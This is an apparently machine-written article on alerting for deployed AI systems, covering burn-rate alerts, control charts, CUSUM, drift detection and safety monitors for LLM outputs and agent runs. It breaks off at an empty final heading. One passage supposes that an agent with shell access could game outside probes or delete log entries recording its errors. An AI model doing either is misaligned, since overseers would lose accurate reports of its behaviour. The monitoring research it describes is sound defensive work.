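# Alerting and on-call practice for deployed AI systems

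## Alerts and on-call duty for conventional software

Alerting means automatically notifying people when a measured signal from a running system meets a set condition. The signal might be the share of requests that fail or the time a website takes to load. On-call duty is a rotation in which engineers take turns answering the most urgent alerts and starting the response, day and night, including weekends. Teams that run AI systems adopted both practices from conventional software, along with their terms and many of their calculations.

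Much of the practice comes from Google, where site reliability engineering (SRE) began more than twenty years ago. Google's engineers published their methods in two handbooks, *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) and *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018). The books are one company's account of what worked there, and their numbers come from experience rather than controlled trials.

### From a measurement to a person

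A web service counts the requests it receives and the requests that fail. A separate monitoring system collects these counts at short intervals, computes the fraction of requests that failed over a recent period, and compares it with a threshold an engineer has set. When the fraction exceeds the threshold, the system sends an alert.

An alert's destination determines how quickly someone must respond. In Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the first handbook, an alert sent to a pager is a page and one sent to a bug queue is a ticket. A page interrupts someone at any hour and requires a response within minutes, while someone handles a ticket within days, during working hours. The chapter also lists email alerts, but it notes that people rarely read them and favors a dashboard for problems that are not yet critical. Rabenstein (2016), in slides comparing Google's terms with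 those of the music service SoundCloud, sorted monitoring outputs by the response required: act immediately, act eventually, or do nothing and keep the record for diagnosis.

Evernote, which makes a note-taking app, adopted a scheme like this after moving its servers to Google's cloud, according to Google's *On-Call*, a chapter of the second handbook. P1 events, which had to require immediate action and threaten a reliability target, paged the on-call engineer. P2 events, which customers mostly would not see, went out by email for the next business day, and P3 events only fed dashboards and similar records. After a page, the engineer judged the effect on users and assigned a severity level from 1 to 3, which determined who responded and how fast. Severity 1 brought in an incident manager, a scribe and a communications lead, while the on-call engineer handled severities 2 and 3.

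Required response times and the burden of being on call vary with the service. Google allows five minutes for a network outage that costs revenue, so the engineer must keep a connected laptop within reach and cannot travel. It allows thirty minutes for a stuck batch of customer orders, which is enough time for a short errand. Failing backups of a database that has not yet launched get a ticket and no response outside working hours.

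When starting work on an alert, the engineer turns to the runbook (Google calls it a playbook), which gives the steps for diagnosing and containing a known kind of failure. Google's teams usually write an entry whenever they create an alert. In *My Philosophy on Alerting*, the essay that Google's monitoring chapter grew from, Ewaschuk preferred short entries. He thought a team with a long flow chart was probably spending time documenting faults that it should have spent fixing them. The engineer's first job is to reduce the harm to users, before looking for the underlying cause.

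Engineers judge an alert rule by its precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem; its recall, the share of real problems that raise an alert; and its detection delay, the time from the start of a problem to its alert. *Alerting on SLOs*, the chapter on thresholds in Google's second handbook, adds reset time, which is how long an alert keeps firing after the problem has gone. Making a rule more sensitive tends to improve recall and shorten detection delay but lower precision.

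### When to wake someone

A team should page when the expected harm of waiting until working hours exceeds the cost of interrupting someone. Let p be the probability that the alert points to a real problem, H(morning) the harm if the response starts when people come to work, H(now) the harm if it starts at once, and C the cost of the interruption. The rule is then:

p × [H(morning) − H(now)] > C

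Google's monitoring chapter lists questions an engineer should ask about any new alert, including whether the action is urgent or could wait until morning. Ewaschuk's version of this question adds two longer delays, until the end of the weekend and until the next quarter.

Whether to page someone depends more on how soon the harm will come than on how large it is. A full disk can bring a service down, but Ewaschuk would page for it only when time is short. If a storage quota is more than 80% used and will run out within four hours at the current rate of growth, the alert should page someone. If it will run out in four days, a ticket is enough, and a team that acts on such tickets will rarely be paged about storage.

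C is larger than it looks. A page interrupts work or sleep, and people who receive too many begin to ignore them, so a needless page makes the next real one less likely to get proper attention. Low precision also reduces the left-hand side of the inequality. Ewaschuk considered an alert broken if it was right less than half the time, and thought that even one with a false alarm rate of one in ten should be reexamined.

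In practice, H is hard to estimate because few teams can put a price on an hour of errors. Google avoided this problem by agreeing in advance how much a service may fail, then measuring how quickly a problem uses up that allowance.

### Objectives, budgets and burn rates

A service level objective (SLO) is a target share of good events over a period, such as 99.9% of requests answered correctly in 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget. A service with a million requests a month may fail a thousand of them, and a complete outage uses up the month's budget in 43 minutes. The burn rate is the observed share of bad events divided by the error budget. If 0.1% of requests fail, the burn rate is 1 and the budget lasts 30 days, while a 1% failure rate gives a burn rate of 10 and uses up the budget in three days.

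The obvious alert fires whenever more than 0.1% of requests have failed in the last ten minutes. It detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, but Google rejects it for its poor precision. Ten minutes at that error rate use only 0.02% of the monthly error budget, and a team could receive 144 such alerts in a day, ignore them all and still meet its reliability objective. A 36-hour window prevents these excess alerts because the alert then fires only after 5% of the budget has been used. It still detects a total outage in just over two minutes, but then keeps firing for another 36 hours.

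Many monitoring systems let teams measure errors over a short window and delay the alert until errors have stayed high for an hour. With that delay, a total outage would use 140% of the month's error budget before anyone was alerted. Worse, any momentary dip in errors restarts the hour, so a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten may never raise an alert.

Google's preferred method starts from a share of the budget worth reacting to and works back to the threshold. At a constant burn rate b, a window of w hours uses up a fraction f of the budget for a period of P hours:

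f = b × w / P, and therefore b = f × P / w

Thirty days are 720 hours, so using 2% of the budget in one hour is a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 / 1 = 14.4. Using 5% in six hours is a burn rate of 0.05 × 720 / 6 = 6, and using 10% in three days is a burn rate of 0.10 × 720 / 72 = 1. Multiplying these burn rates by the 0.1% budget gives error rates of 1.44%, 0.6% and 0.1%.

A single rule of this kind misses burn rates below its threshold. If a team alerts only when 5% of the budget is spent in one hour, the threshold is a burn rate of 36, and a service that burns at 35 exhausts its budget in 20.5 hours without triggering an alert. This is why teams combine fast and slow rules. Google recommends paging at burn rates of 14.4 and 6 and opening a ticket at 1, and its full configuration adds another ticket rule at 3. It offers these as starting values for each team to adjust.

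| Budget spent | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Response | Further budget lost in 16 hours | Further budget lost in 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | Page | 32% | 128% |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | Page | 13% | 53% |
| 10% | 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | Ticket | 7% | 27% |
| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | Ticket | 2% | 9% |

The losses on the right come from the same formula and show how much of the month's allowance is lost by waiting at each threshold. Sixteen hours is the gap from five in the afternoon to nine the next morning, and 64 hours is a weekend. At a burn rate of 14.4, leaving the problem until Monday uses more than the entire month's allowance. At a burn rate of 1, it uses about a tenth, so nobody needs to be woken. The six-hour rule is the debatable one, and Google accepts that the team running a busy service may prefer to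 make it a ticket, depending on who covers weekends and holidays.

Detection delay shortens as the problem gets worse. For an error rate e that begins suddenly and stays constant, Google's *How to alert on SLOs*, a blog post on putting the chapter into practice, has the formula:

time to fire = (1 − SLO) / e × w × b

The 14.4 rule fires after 52 seconds in a total outage and after about 17 minutes if 5% of requests fail. An error rate of 1% never reaches that rule's threshold, but it triggers the six-hour rule after 3 hours and 36 minutes. An error rate of 0.2% produces a ticket after a day and a half.

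The short window makes the alert stop soon after a problem ends. Suppose 15% of requests fail for ten minutes and the service then recovers. The one-hour average crosses the 14.4 threshold about five minutes into the incident and stays above it for an hour after the errors stop, because the window still includes the minutes with errors. The five-minute average drops back five minutes after recovery. A rule that requires both averages to be high stops firing almost as soon as the problem ends, so an engineer who is still getting the alert knows that errors are still using up the budget. The five-minute window would not be enough on its own, since five minutes at a burn rate of 14.4 use less than 0.2% of the budget. Google's guideline is to make the short window one-twelfth of the long one.

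Error-budget alerts are less useful for services with little traffic. If a service receives ten requests an hour and one fails, the error rate for that hour is 10% and the burn rate is 100 (Google's text gives 1,000, apparently by mistake). That one failure uses 13.9% of the month's error budget and pages someone for what may have been a passing glitch. Google suggests generating artificial requests, pooling related services, having clients retry, or accepting a lower objective. However, artificial requests can keep succeeding while real users see errors. Google also concedes that when individual requests are valuable and nobody will retry them, a team may want to investigate every failure, in which case an alert on the error budget comes too late.

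The formula also fails at extreme targets. With an objective of 90%, a total outage has a burn rate of only 10 and uses 1.4% of the budget in an hour, so an alert set to page at 2% an hour can never fire. With an objective of 99.999%, a total outage uses up the month's budget in 26 seconds, which is shorter than the interval at which many monitoring systems collect data. No on-call engineer can respond that quickly, so the protection has to come from the design. For instance, if each change is released to 1% of users first, a change that fails completely for those users takes 43 minutes to use up the budget.

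The burn-rate rules are still in use. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, the documentation of a commercial monitoring product, has the same one-hour and six-hour rules, and Dedesko and Mariani (2025) rebuilt the two paging rules for a service on Google's cloud in *How to implement multi-window, multi-burn-rate alerts with Grafana Cloud*. Malesevic and Heiser wrote in *AI in SRE*, a Google blog post of May 2026, that a single static threshold is hard to define for a product whose customers run very different workloads, and that Google now adds alerts on departures from normal behaviour. Google's first handbook had advised against "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds.

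### Why pages follow symptoms

An objective counts the failures that users experience, and Google's authors want pages to be based on those failures too. Such failures are symptoms, such as slow responses or error messages, as distinct from their causes, such as an overloaded processor. Ewaschuk argued that users care only whether their queries fail, not whether a database server is down.

Ewaschuk's reasons for alerting on symptoms rather than causes were mostly practical. A team has to catch the symptom anyway, because it can arise from causes that nobody has thought of. Separate alerts for causes then produce duplicates, each with its own threshold to maintain. A cause also may not lead to the symptom. Engineers may have taken a server offline on purpose, or the software may switch to another machine without anyone noticing. Ewaschuk advised measuring close to the user, often at the load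 balancer that distributes incoming requests, where a broken server shows up only if its failures reach users.

Evernote's experience fits the argument. In its own data centre, a few dropped network packets reliably meant that a machine was about to fail. In the cloud, they were a much less reliable sign of failure, and the company switched from alerting on details of its database to alerting on how responsive the service was. Its engineers reported spending fewer hours on brief glitches and sleeping more, though they gave no figures.

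Teams sometimes have to alert on the cause of a problem instead of its symptoms. A nearly full disk produces no symptoms until it is too late. A known fault that affects 0.001% of requests in a service with 99.99% availability does produce a symptom, but it is hard to distinguish from the ordinary errors.

A symptom also gives little indication of how to fix the problem. Ewaschuk's remedy was to keep the rules about causes but stop them from paging anyone, and to include in each page a short list of the ones currently firing. Majors, Fong-Jones and Miranda (2026) go further in *Observability Engineering, 2nd Edition*. They argue that SLO alerts computed from metrics alone are not actionable, because they give no guidance on the underlying problem, and that teams should compute them from detailed records of individual events instead.

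A symptom-based alert also doesn't help if its target is wrong. Google reports that its storage service Bigtable once had an objective for mean performance, which the slowest 5% of requests dragged down. Engineers received so many pages and emails that they often missed the few problems that affected users. The team temporarily moved the objective to the 75th percentile of response time, switched off the email alerts, and used the time this freed to fix the underlying storage software.

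### How much one person can carry

Google limits on-call work by time and by number of incidents. Google's *Being On-Call* reserves at least half of an SRE's time for engineering projects and allows no more than a quarter for being on call. A primary and a secondary engineer are always on call, usually for a week at a time. If each engineer may serve one week in four, a team at a single site needs at least eight people. A team split between two sites needs about six people at each, but its rotation can follow daylight so that nobody works the night shift.

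Google found that an incident takes six hours on average, including analysis, repair and the written review, so the limit for a twelve-hour shift is two. A typical shift should have none. If a known fault pages someone every day, one or two unexpected failures will push the shift over the limit.

Too little on-call work also causes trouble, because engineers lose touch with the system and discover the gaps in their knowledge during an emergency. Google therefore wants everyone on call at least once or twice a quarter, with rehearsals of past incidents in between. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* has the same ceiling of two events per shift but considers it a waste of the engineer's time if there is consistently fewer than one. That is hard to reconcile with a typical shift that has none.

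The limit applies to incidents, and one incident can set off many alerts. Google recommends grouping related alerts to keep the ratio of alerts to incidents close to one to one. Not everyone finds this natural. Rabenstein describes an outage that took down all of SoundCloud but set off only one page. In its review, the company complained that such a bad outage should have produced more.

The two-incident limit means that each new paging rule must be justified. Google recommends running a new alert in test mode for about a week, perhaps emailing its author each time it fires, and using the results to predict how many pages it will add. The team then approves or rejects it. Google also wants every page to require some thought from the person who answers. If the response is mechanical, a script should carry it out, and if the underlying fault keeps coming back, someone should fix it. If the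 load is still too high, an SRE team can hand the pager back to the developers until the system improves.

### What the method takes for granted

An AI product still runs on servers, and burn-rate alerts catch its crashes and timeouts as they would for any other software. Describing its other failures requires a few more terms. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell (a text interface for running commands), a browser or company software. A trajectory is the record of one agent run, including messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. A judge model grades the quality of another model's answers. From here on, a monitor is a model or classifier that examines trajectories for unsafe or unauthorized behaviour. Agents and judge models are already used in on-call work. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues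 that has the same short title as the blog post, describes an agent that investigates production alerts and a judge model that compares its work with what human experts did.

The same white paper calls SLOs and error budgets the industry standard. They work because of several properties of ordinary software, the most basic being that its failures can be counted immediately. A five-minute window is useful only if failed requests can be identified within five minutes. A web server usually makes this possible by returning an error code. Google's monitoring chapter describes a harder case, in which a request returns a success code with the wrong content, and only an end-to-end test will detect the failure. A wrong answer from an AI model is this kind of failure. It may be identified days later by a user, or by a judge model that makes mistakes of its own, so a burn rate for answer quality can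 be both late and inaccurate.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues add that conventional measurements detect only the failure modes engineers already know about, because teams tend to write alerts in reaction to past incidents. Google now runs Detectr, a system that groups complaints from social media, support requests and forums into reports of possible outages. Google says Detectr has spared customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total.

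Engineers can also usually reproduce a fault in ordinary software. Google expects its engineers to look for the root cause of every page and ask which test would have caught it, and it warns that a problem dismissed as transient tends to return. Finding root causes was already getting harder in very large systems before AI. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails. AI makes the search harder even within a single component. Malesevic and Heiser describe the AI-based systems that Google now uses to run its services as "not always deterministic". If the same input can produce different outputs, one successful replay proves little.

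Rolling back to the previous version usually restores service before anyone understands what went wrong. Google advises teams to roll back first, then fix the fault and release again. At 99.99% availability, a service has an error budget of only about 13 minutes per quarter, and building a corrected version can take longer than that. Google's advice includes a caveat for faults that have corrupted data, because returning to the old version does not restore the data. Nor does it undo an agent's actions, such as sending messages or deleting files. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the volume of code AI now writes also makes rollbacks harder. If dozens of changes have gone out since the last good version, going back may also remove security patches. They favour switching off only the faulty feature or generating a targeted fix.

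Engineers who set up alerts for a web server don't usually worry that it will deliberately hide its faults. Google's teams rely partly on counts and logs that the service produces, and partly on probes that test it from outside as a user would. Both can mislead by accident, as when a crashed process stops reporting, but a broken server does not detect probes and serve them better than customers, or delete the log entries that record its errors. An agent with shell access may be able to do either if its permissions allow it, and much of a trajectory is text that the agent wrote. For the agents in Google's own production systems, Papapanagiotou and colleagues require an identity separate from any human user's and an immutable record of every action.

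## Statistical alarms for learned models, from control charts to current methods

A learned model, one whose behaviour comes from training data, returns no error code when its answer is wrong, so burn-rate rules have no ready count of these failures. Teams have to estimate the failure rate from a sample of graded answers, then decide whether a change in the estimate is real or due to chance. Factory statisticians faced the same decision a century ago, and several current methods for AI descend from theirs.

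### Why the failures are silent

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists what a learned model depends on besides its code, including the incoming data, the operating environment, the software that uses the model's output, and feedback from the system's own use. Any of these can change while the servers stay healthy. If an upstream database starts recording prices in cents instead of dollars, a pricing model will still return well-formed numbers, but they may be wrong. A recommendation model can keep its measured accuracy while its users become less satisfied, and an agent can reach a correct final answer through an unsafe action.

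Comparing each answer with the correct one, called the label, would reveal most of these failures, but outside the laboratory labels often come late or never. A lender waits months to learn whether a borrower repays. Most people who get a wrong answer from a chatbot don't report it. Acting on the model's output can also prevent anyone from learning the label, since a bank that blocks a payment as fraudulent may never find out whether it was. Fifteen of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed name missing or late labels as an obstacle.

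Suppose a team gets around this by having staff or a judge model grade 500 randomly chosen answers a day. On a normal day about 10% fail, but today 11% did. The team needs to know whether the system has got worse.

### Shewhart's limit and Page's running sum

Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, developed the control chart in the 1920s to answer this kind of question about manufactured parts. A Shewhart chart plots one value per period and raises an alarm when a value crosses a limit, usually set three standard deviations from the normal mean. It checks each value separately, so a long run of slightly bad days triggers no alarm unless one day's value crosses the limit.

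E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published an alternative in 1954, a few years after Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, as a short history from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, recounts. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries small excesses forward:

S_t = max(0, S_{t-1} + x_t − m − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

x_t is the value for period t, here the percentage of graded answers that failed on day t, and m is its normal mean, 10%. The allowance k is how far x_t can exceed m without increasing the running sum S_t, which starts at zero, and h is the alarm limit. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the sum from becoming negative during a long good spell, which would delay the alarm after a later decline.

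With k at half a percentage point, daily failure rates of 11.2%, 10.9%, 9.8% and 11.6% take the sum to 0.7, 1.1, 0.4 and 1.5. None of those days would attract attention alone, but the sum rises over the four days.

Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the rule that k should be half the shift the team wants to detect. Among all CUSUMs with the same false-alarm rate, the one with this k has the shortest average delay in detecting a shift of that size.

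### A rise from 10% to 11%

Because the team grades only a sample, the daily failure share varies even when the system doesn't change. Its standard deviation is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) = 0.0134, or 1.34 percentage points.

A three-sigma limit, set three standard deviations above the mean, is therefore 10 + 3 × 1.34 = 14.0%. If the daily shares are approximately normally distributed, a healthy system exceeds this limit with probability 0.00135 on any day, so false alarms occur on average every 1 / 0.00135, or about 740, days. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, from the documentation for the statistics product SigmaXL, uses the same calculation to get an average of one false alarm every 370 observations for a chart with limits on both sides.

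If the true failure rate rises to 11%, the mean moves up by 1 / 1.34 = 0.745 standard deviations. The limit is then 3 − 0.745 = 2.255 standard deviations above the new mean, and a day's failure rate exceeds it with probability 0.0121. The average wait for an alarm is 1 / 0.0121, or about 83 days.

For the CUSUM, k is half of the one-point rise, or 0.373 standard deviations. The limit h has to give the same 740 days between false alarms. CUSUM waiting times have no simple exact formula, but an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund is close enough:

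average wait ≈ (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²), where b = h + 1.166

All quantities are in standard deviations, and d is the true mean minus m minus k, the average daily change in the sum before the floor at zero takes effect. In a healthy system d = −0.373. Setting the average wait to 740 days gives b = 7.19, so h = 6.02 standard deviations, or 8.1 percentage points. After the rise d = +0.373, and the formula becomes

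(0.005 + 5.357 − 1) / 0.278 = 15.7 days.

A rougher calculation also gives about 16 days for the CUSUM to detect the decline, since the sum grows by an average of half a point a day at 11% and must reach 8.1. With the same number of false alarms, the daily limit takes about 83 days.

Siegmund's approximation is accurate enough for this purpose. For a two-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4.7749, it gives 373 observations between false alarms, compared with 370.4 from SigmaXL. Knoth (2024), in *Statistical Process Control*, documents a free software package that sets up a CUSUM for any chosen false-alarm rate.

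The ranking reverses for large jumps, but both alarms detect those quickly. The table's figures apply when the CUSUM starts from zero and the daily spread stays at 1.34 points.

| True failure rate | Average days to alarm, three-sigma daily limit | Average days to alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 740 | 740 |
| 11% | 83 | 16 |
| 12% | 15 | 6 |
| 13% | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 15% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
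| 20% | 1.0 | 1.1 |

If the failure rate doubles to 20%, the daily limit almost certainly fires on the first day, and the CUSUM fires on the first or second. A team worried about both kinds of failure can run both charts and accept a few more false alarms.

The assumption about spread affects the daily limit more than the CUSUM. Failure shares vary slightly more at 11% than at 10%, and allowing for this cuts the daily limit's 83 days to about 65 but leaves the CUSUM at about 16. The choice of k has little effect. Bourazas gives half a standard deviation as the usual default, and with that value the CUSUM would take 16.4 days instead of 15.7.

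### Buying speed with false alarms

Lowering the daily limit to two standard deviations cuts the average wait to detect the one-point rise from 83 days to about 10, but a healthy system then raises a false alarm every 44 days. The CUSUM does better because it also uses results from earlier days, which the daily limit ignores. Grading 2,000 answers a day instead of 500 also helps because it halves the standard deviation. A limit of three standard deviations then detects the same rise in 15 days.

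These are averages, and individual waits vary a lot. According to SigmaXL, the standard deviation of the time between false alarms on a Shewhart chart is about as large as its mean. The time to detect a real change is just as variable. In one case out of ten, the daily limit in the example would take more than six months to detect the rise.

If each chart gives one false alarm every two years, a team with a hundred charts, split by product, language and customer type, would get about one a week. This arithmetic assumes that days are independent and that the normal mean is stable. If customers ask harder questions on weekdays, the chart has to allow for that. If a judge model does the grading, an update to it can change the failure share even when the product has not changed.

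### Drift alerts and harm

Many teams have no daily grades, so they monitor for drift, which is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs or outputs. A drift alert compares recent data with a reference set, such as the training data or last month's traffic, and fires when the difference passes a threshold.

The population stability index is a common measure of the difference between current data and reference data. It sorts the data into categories and adds up (a − r) × ln(a / r) over all of them, where r is a category's share of the reference data and a is its share now. If the share of questions in Spanish rises from 10% to 20%, the index is 0.069 for Spanish plus 0.012 for everything else, or 0.081. The calculation doesn't include whether the model's answers are correct, so the index is the same whether the model handles Spanish as well as English, which would make the shift harmless,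 or handles it badly, which would harm many people.

Statistical tests for drift also become too sensitive as traffic grows. With a million questions a day, the standard deviation of a 10% share is only 0.03 percentage points. A rise to 10.1% is more than three standard deviations, so it would trigger a three-sigma alert even though no user would notice the difference. Naveed and colleagues list this excessive sensitivity as an open problem, along with seasonal variation and noise that teams cannot tell apart from real drift.

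Harm can also occur without drift in the inputs. If a country changes its tax law, people may ask the same questions in the same proportions as before, but some of the old answers will be wrong. This is concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. Changes in input features are among the properties the 94 sources monitor most often, while only two monitor concept drift. A team usually needs labels to detect it.

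So a drift alert is better used as a reason to grade some answers than as evidence of a failure. For instance, a team can use the alert to focus this week's human grading on the Spanish questions.

### Stretching a few human labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines reliable but expensive human grades with grades from judge models, which are cheap but make systematic errors. It defines a shift as harmful, regardless of drift, when the average loss since deployment (for right-or-wrong answers, the failure rate) exceeds the loss under normal conditions by more than a tolerance.

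At each step the method takes a small batch of answers with human labels and a larger batch without them. A second model supplies its own label for every item in both batches. The estimated failure rate is

estimate = η × M(unlabelled) + H − η × M(labelled)

where M(unlabelled) is the failure rate in the large batch according to the second model, H is the failure rate in the small batch according to humans, and M(labelled) is the second model's figure for that same small batch. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model.

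Suppose η is 1 and the second model finds that 8% of the unlabelled answers are wrong. In the human-graded batch it finds 9% wrong, while humans find 12%. The second model is missing three points, so the corrected estimate is 8 + 12 − 9 = 11%. The correction works on average however poor the second model is, because its bias appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. A better model reduces the noise, which brings the alarm forward. Zhang and colleagues derive the best weight:

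η = Cov(human-graded loss, model-graded loss) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(model-graded loss)]

where n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled items. If the second model's verdicts have no relation to the human ones, the covariance is zero and the method falls back on human labels alone. In practice they estimate η from earlier steps only, since using the current batch to set its own weight could bias the result.

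The alarm fires when a lower confidence bound on the average loss since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the normal loss plus the tolerance. The lower bound holds at all steps simultaneously, so a team can check it after every batch without increasing the risk of a false alarm. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit, which was 25% in most of the experiments. By contrast, a control chart with a three-sigma daily limit has a 39% chance of a false alarm within a year and is certain to raise one eventually.

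Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answering benchmark questions. Each step had one human-labelled item and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200 they added questions the model could not answer correctly, and the true average loss passed the tolerance at step 280. Their method raised its alarm at about step 500, about 220 steps after the breach, while a method that used only the human labels took about 250 steps, raising its alarm at about step 530. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at step 450 on average. In a separate test on images with gradually increasing noise, the breach came at step 600, and the combined method raised its alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for the human-label method. An earlier method that used no labels had not raised an alarm when the experiment ended.

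The gain is modest, and much of the remaining delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment. If the change at step 200 was a sudden jump, the average took 80 more steps to pass the tolerance. After 2,000 good steps, the same jump would take 800. Page's floor at zero avoids this problem, but a team using the new method would have to restart its average from time to time, with a new allowance for false alarms each time. The human-labelled items also have to be a random sample. If staff grade only the answers customers complained about, the correction will be wrong.

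### Calibrating a threshold on labelled examples

The methods described so far monitor an average over many answers. An alarm can also monitor a single answer or conversation while the model is still producing it. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) studied such alarms in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. An external model, the verifier, scores the text so far for safety or correctness, and the alarm fires the first time the score falls below a threshold λ, which the team has to choose.

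Schirmer and colleagues choose it using a calibration set, a collection of past examples with known labels. To limit false alarms, they try each candidate threshold on the safe examples, count how many it would have flagged, and keep the highest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × (share of safe examples flagged) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe examples and ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The extra 1/(n + 1) is a penalty for having limited data. With 99 safe examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of them. With fewer than 19, no threshold qualifies, because the penalty alone exceeds 5%.

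This procedure keeps the false-alarm rate below ε on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds ε. A stricter version replaces the observed rate with an upper confidence bound. It keeps the false-alarm rate below ε for all but a small, chosen fraction of calibration sets, but it usually needs more data and detects fewer failures.

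The comparison included these two simple thresholds and two versions of e-valuator, a more elaborate sequential test. E-valuator trains a separate classifier for each step of an answer and uses these classifiers to estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed answer than in a good one. It raises an alarm when this likelihood ratio exceeds a limit. All four methods received the same verifier scores and calibration data.

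Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the mathematics problems, and Mistral-7B solved 26%. All the methods kept false alarms within the limit except the version of e-valuator with the strongest theoretical guarantee, which exceeded the limit on Mistral's answers at targets of 5% and 10%. This is probably because the guarantee assumes exact likelihood ratios, and the classifiers only estimate them. E-valuator detected more of the wrong answers, but the simple thresholds raised their alarms earlier, about halfway through an answer. The speed comparison slightly favors the simple thresholds, because each method's average delay includes only the failures it detected and so leaves out the hard cases it missed.

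The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of test. The monitors detected nearly all the harmful outputs in a dataset for which the verifier had specific training. Detection stayed below 80% on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful behaviour, where the verifier was a general-purpose safety classifier. Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the mathematics verifier with the generating model's own confidence in each word, which takes almost no extra computation to collect. Detection then fell from more than 90% to around 50%, with a false-alarm limit of about 30%.

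A team can instead reverse the calibration to limit missed detections, by taking the lowest threshold that flags enough of the known bad examples. E-valuator does not guarantee a limit on missed detections. Such a guarantee may be more useful for a monitor meant to catch serious harm, but in the experiment a low miss rate came with a high false-alarm rate, especially for Claude.

Both kinds of guarantee assume that future traffic resembles the calibration set. When users or the model change, the team needs new labelled examples, and it may need a drift alert to notice that the old ones are out of date. The team also needs to multiply the false-alarm rate per conversation by volume to estimate workload. At 5%, ten thousand harmless conversations a day produce 500 false alarms, which can easily outnumber the real ones if harm is rare.

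### CUSUM inside an agent run

Labels are even harder to get for agents, which can fail partway through a task by repeating the same tool call, losing track of the goal or building on a corrupted result. The preprint *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) applies Page's sum to the steps of a single run. Its method needs only examples of healthy runs.

At each step the monitor records a numerical summary of the agent's text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and facts about the action such as which tool the agent used and how long it took. A small neural network trained on healthy runs predicts the next step's values. The prediction error, or surprise, takes the place of the daily failure share:

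S_t = max(0, S_{t-1} + z(q_t) − κ)

where q_t is the surprise at step t, z rescales it against healthy runs, and κ is the allowance. The monitor keeps a separate sum for each of the three kinds of data and uses the largest. Dubey sets the alarm limit at the value that only 5% of a held-out group of healthy runs ever exceed. Scoring a step takes about 200 microseconds, whereas a judge model would need a full model call.

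Dubey reports results on 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, but the paper puts the number that used real tools at 770 in one passage and at all 2,823 in another. Most of the failures came from faults that Dubey injected. Across nine sets of runs, the monitor detected 48% to 100% of loops and 17% to 100% of cascading tool errors. In four of the five sets that contained abrupt changes of goal, it detected 66% to 86% of them. It never detected more than 20% of the cases in which a tool returned the wrong document, because the agent kept behaving normally with the bad information.

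Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with a simpler one that scores each step without using earlier ones, much like a Shewhart limit. The advantage of accumulating evidence grew with the length of the run, as it did in the example of the graded answers. The CUSUM detected 9 percentage points more of the failures when a run ended within three steps of the fault, and 40 points more when it lasted nine steps or longer.

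A monitor calibrated on runs by one model, Qwen2.5 7B, did not work on runs by another, Llama 3.1 8B, doing the same tasks. It ranked failed runs above healthy ones only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model's own healthy runs, it ranked failed runs higher 89% of the time. A team would therefore have to recalibrate after changing the model, and Dubey warns that changes to the tools or sampling settings can matter too.

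Dubey also collected 30 runs without injected faults, at a setting that makes the model's output more random. Eleven failed, and the monitor ranked those failures no better than chance. Even after recalibration for that setting, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. It also missed gradual loss of the goal, even though the method is designed to find slow changes. This is probably because the surprise measure compares each step with a prediction from the steps just before it. If the agent drifts slowly, the prediction drifts too, and the surprise never rises above the allowance. The chart of graded answers doesn't have this weakness, because its baseline m stays fixed.

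Simple checks did better than the statistical monitor on these tasks. One of Dubey's checks recomputes an agent's stated total from the tool results it received, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task required. At a normal randomness setting, the two together caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% with 11 false alarms. Dubey designed the checks after looking at failures in those runs, so 120 later runs are a fairer test. On those, the checks caught 93% of failures with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. These tasks had totals to recompute and a known list of required calls, which many real tasks lack.

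Adding a judge model is only a partial remedy. For a simulation, Dubey first assumed that a judge would detect 90% of failures with 2% false alarms, but a real judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected 55% with 5% false alarms. At the measured rates, sending only suspicious steps to the judge recovered 43% of the detections that judging every step would give, down from 82% under the original assumption. The judge caught all 21 changes of goal in the sample but only 18% of the cases with corrupted context. The monitor caught all the corrupted-context cases, so the two may be more useful together than their separate results suggest.

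### How much of this anyone has tested in production

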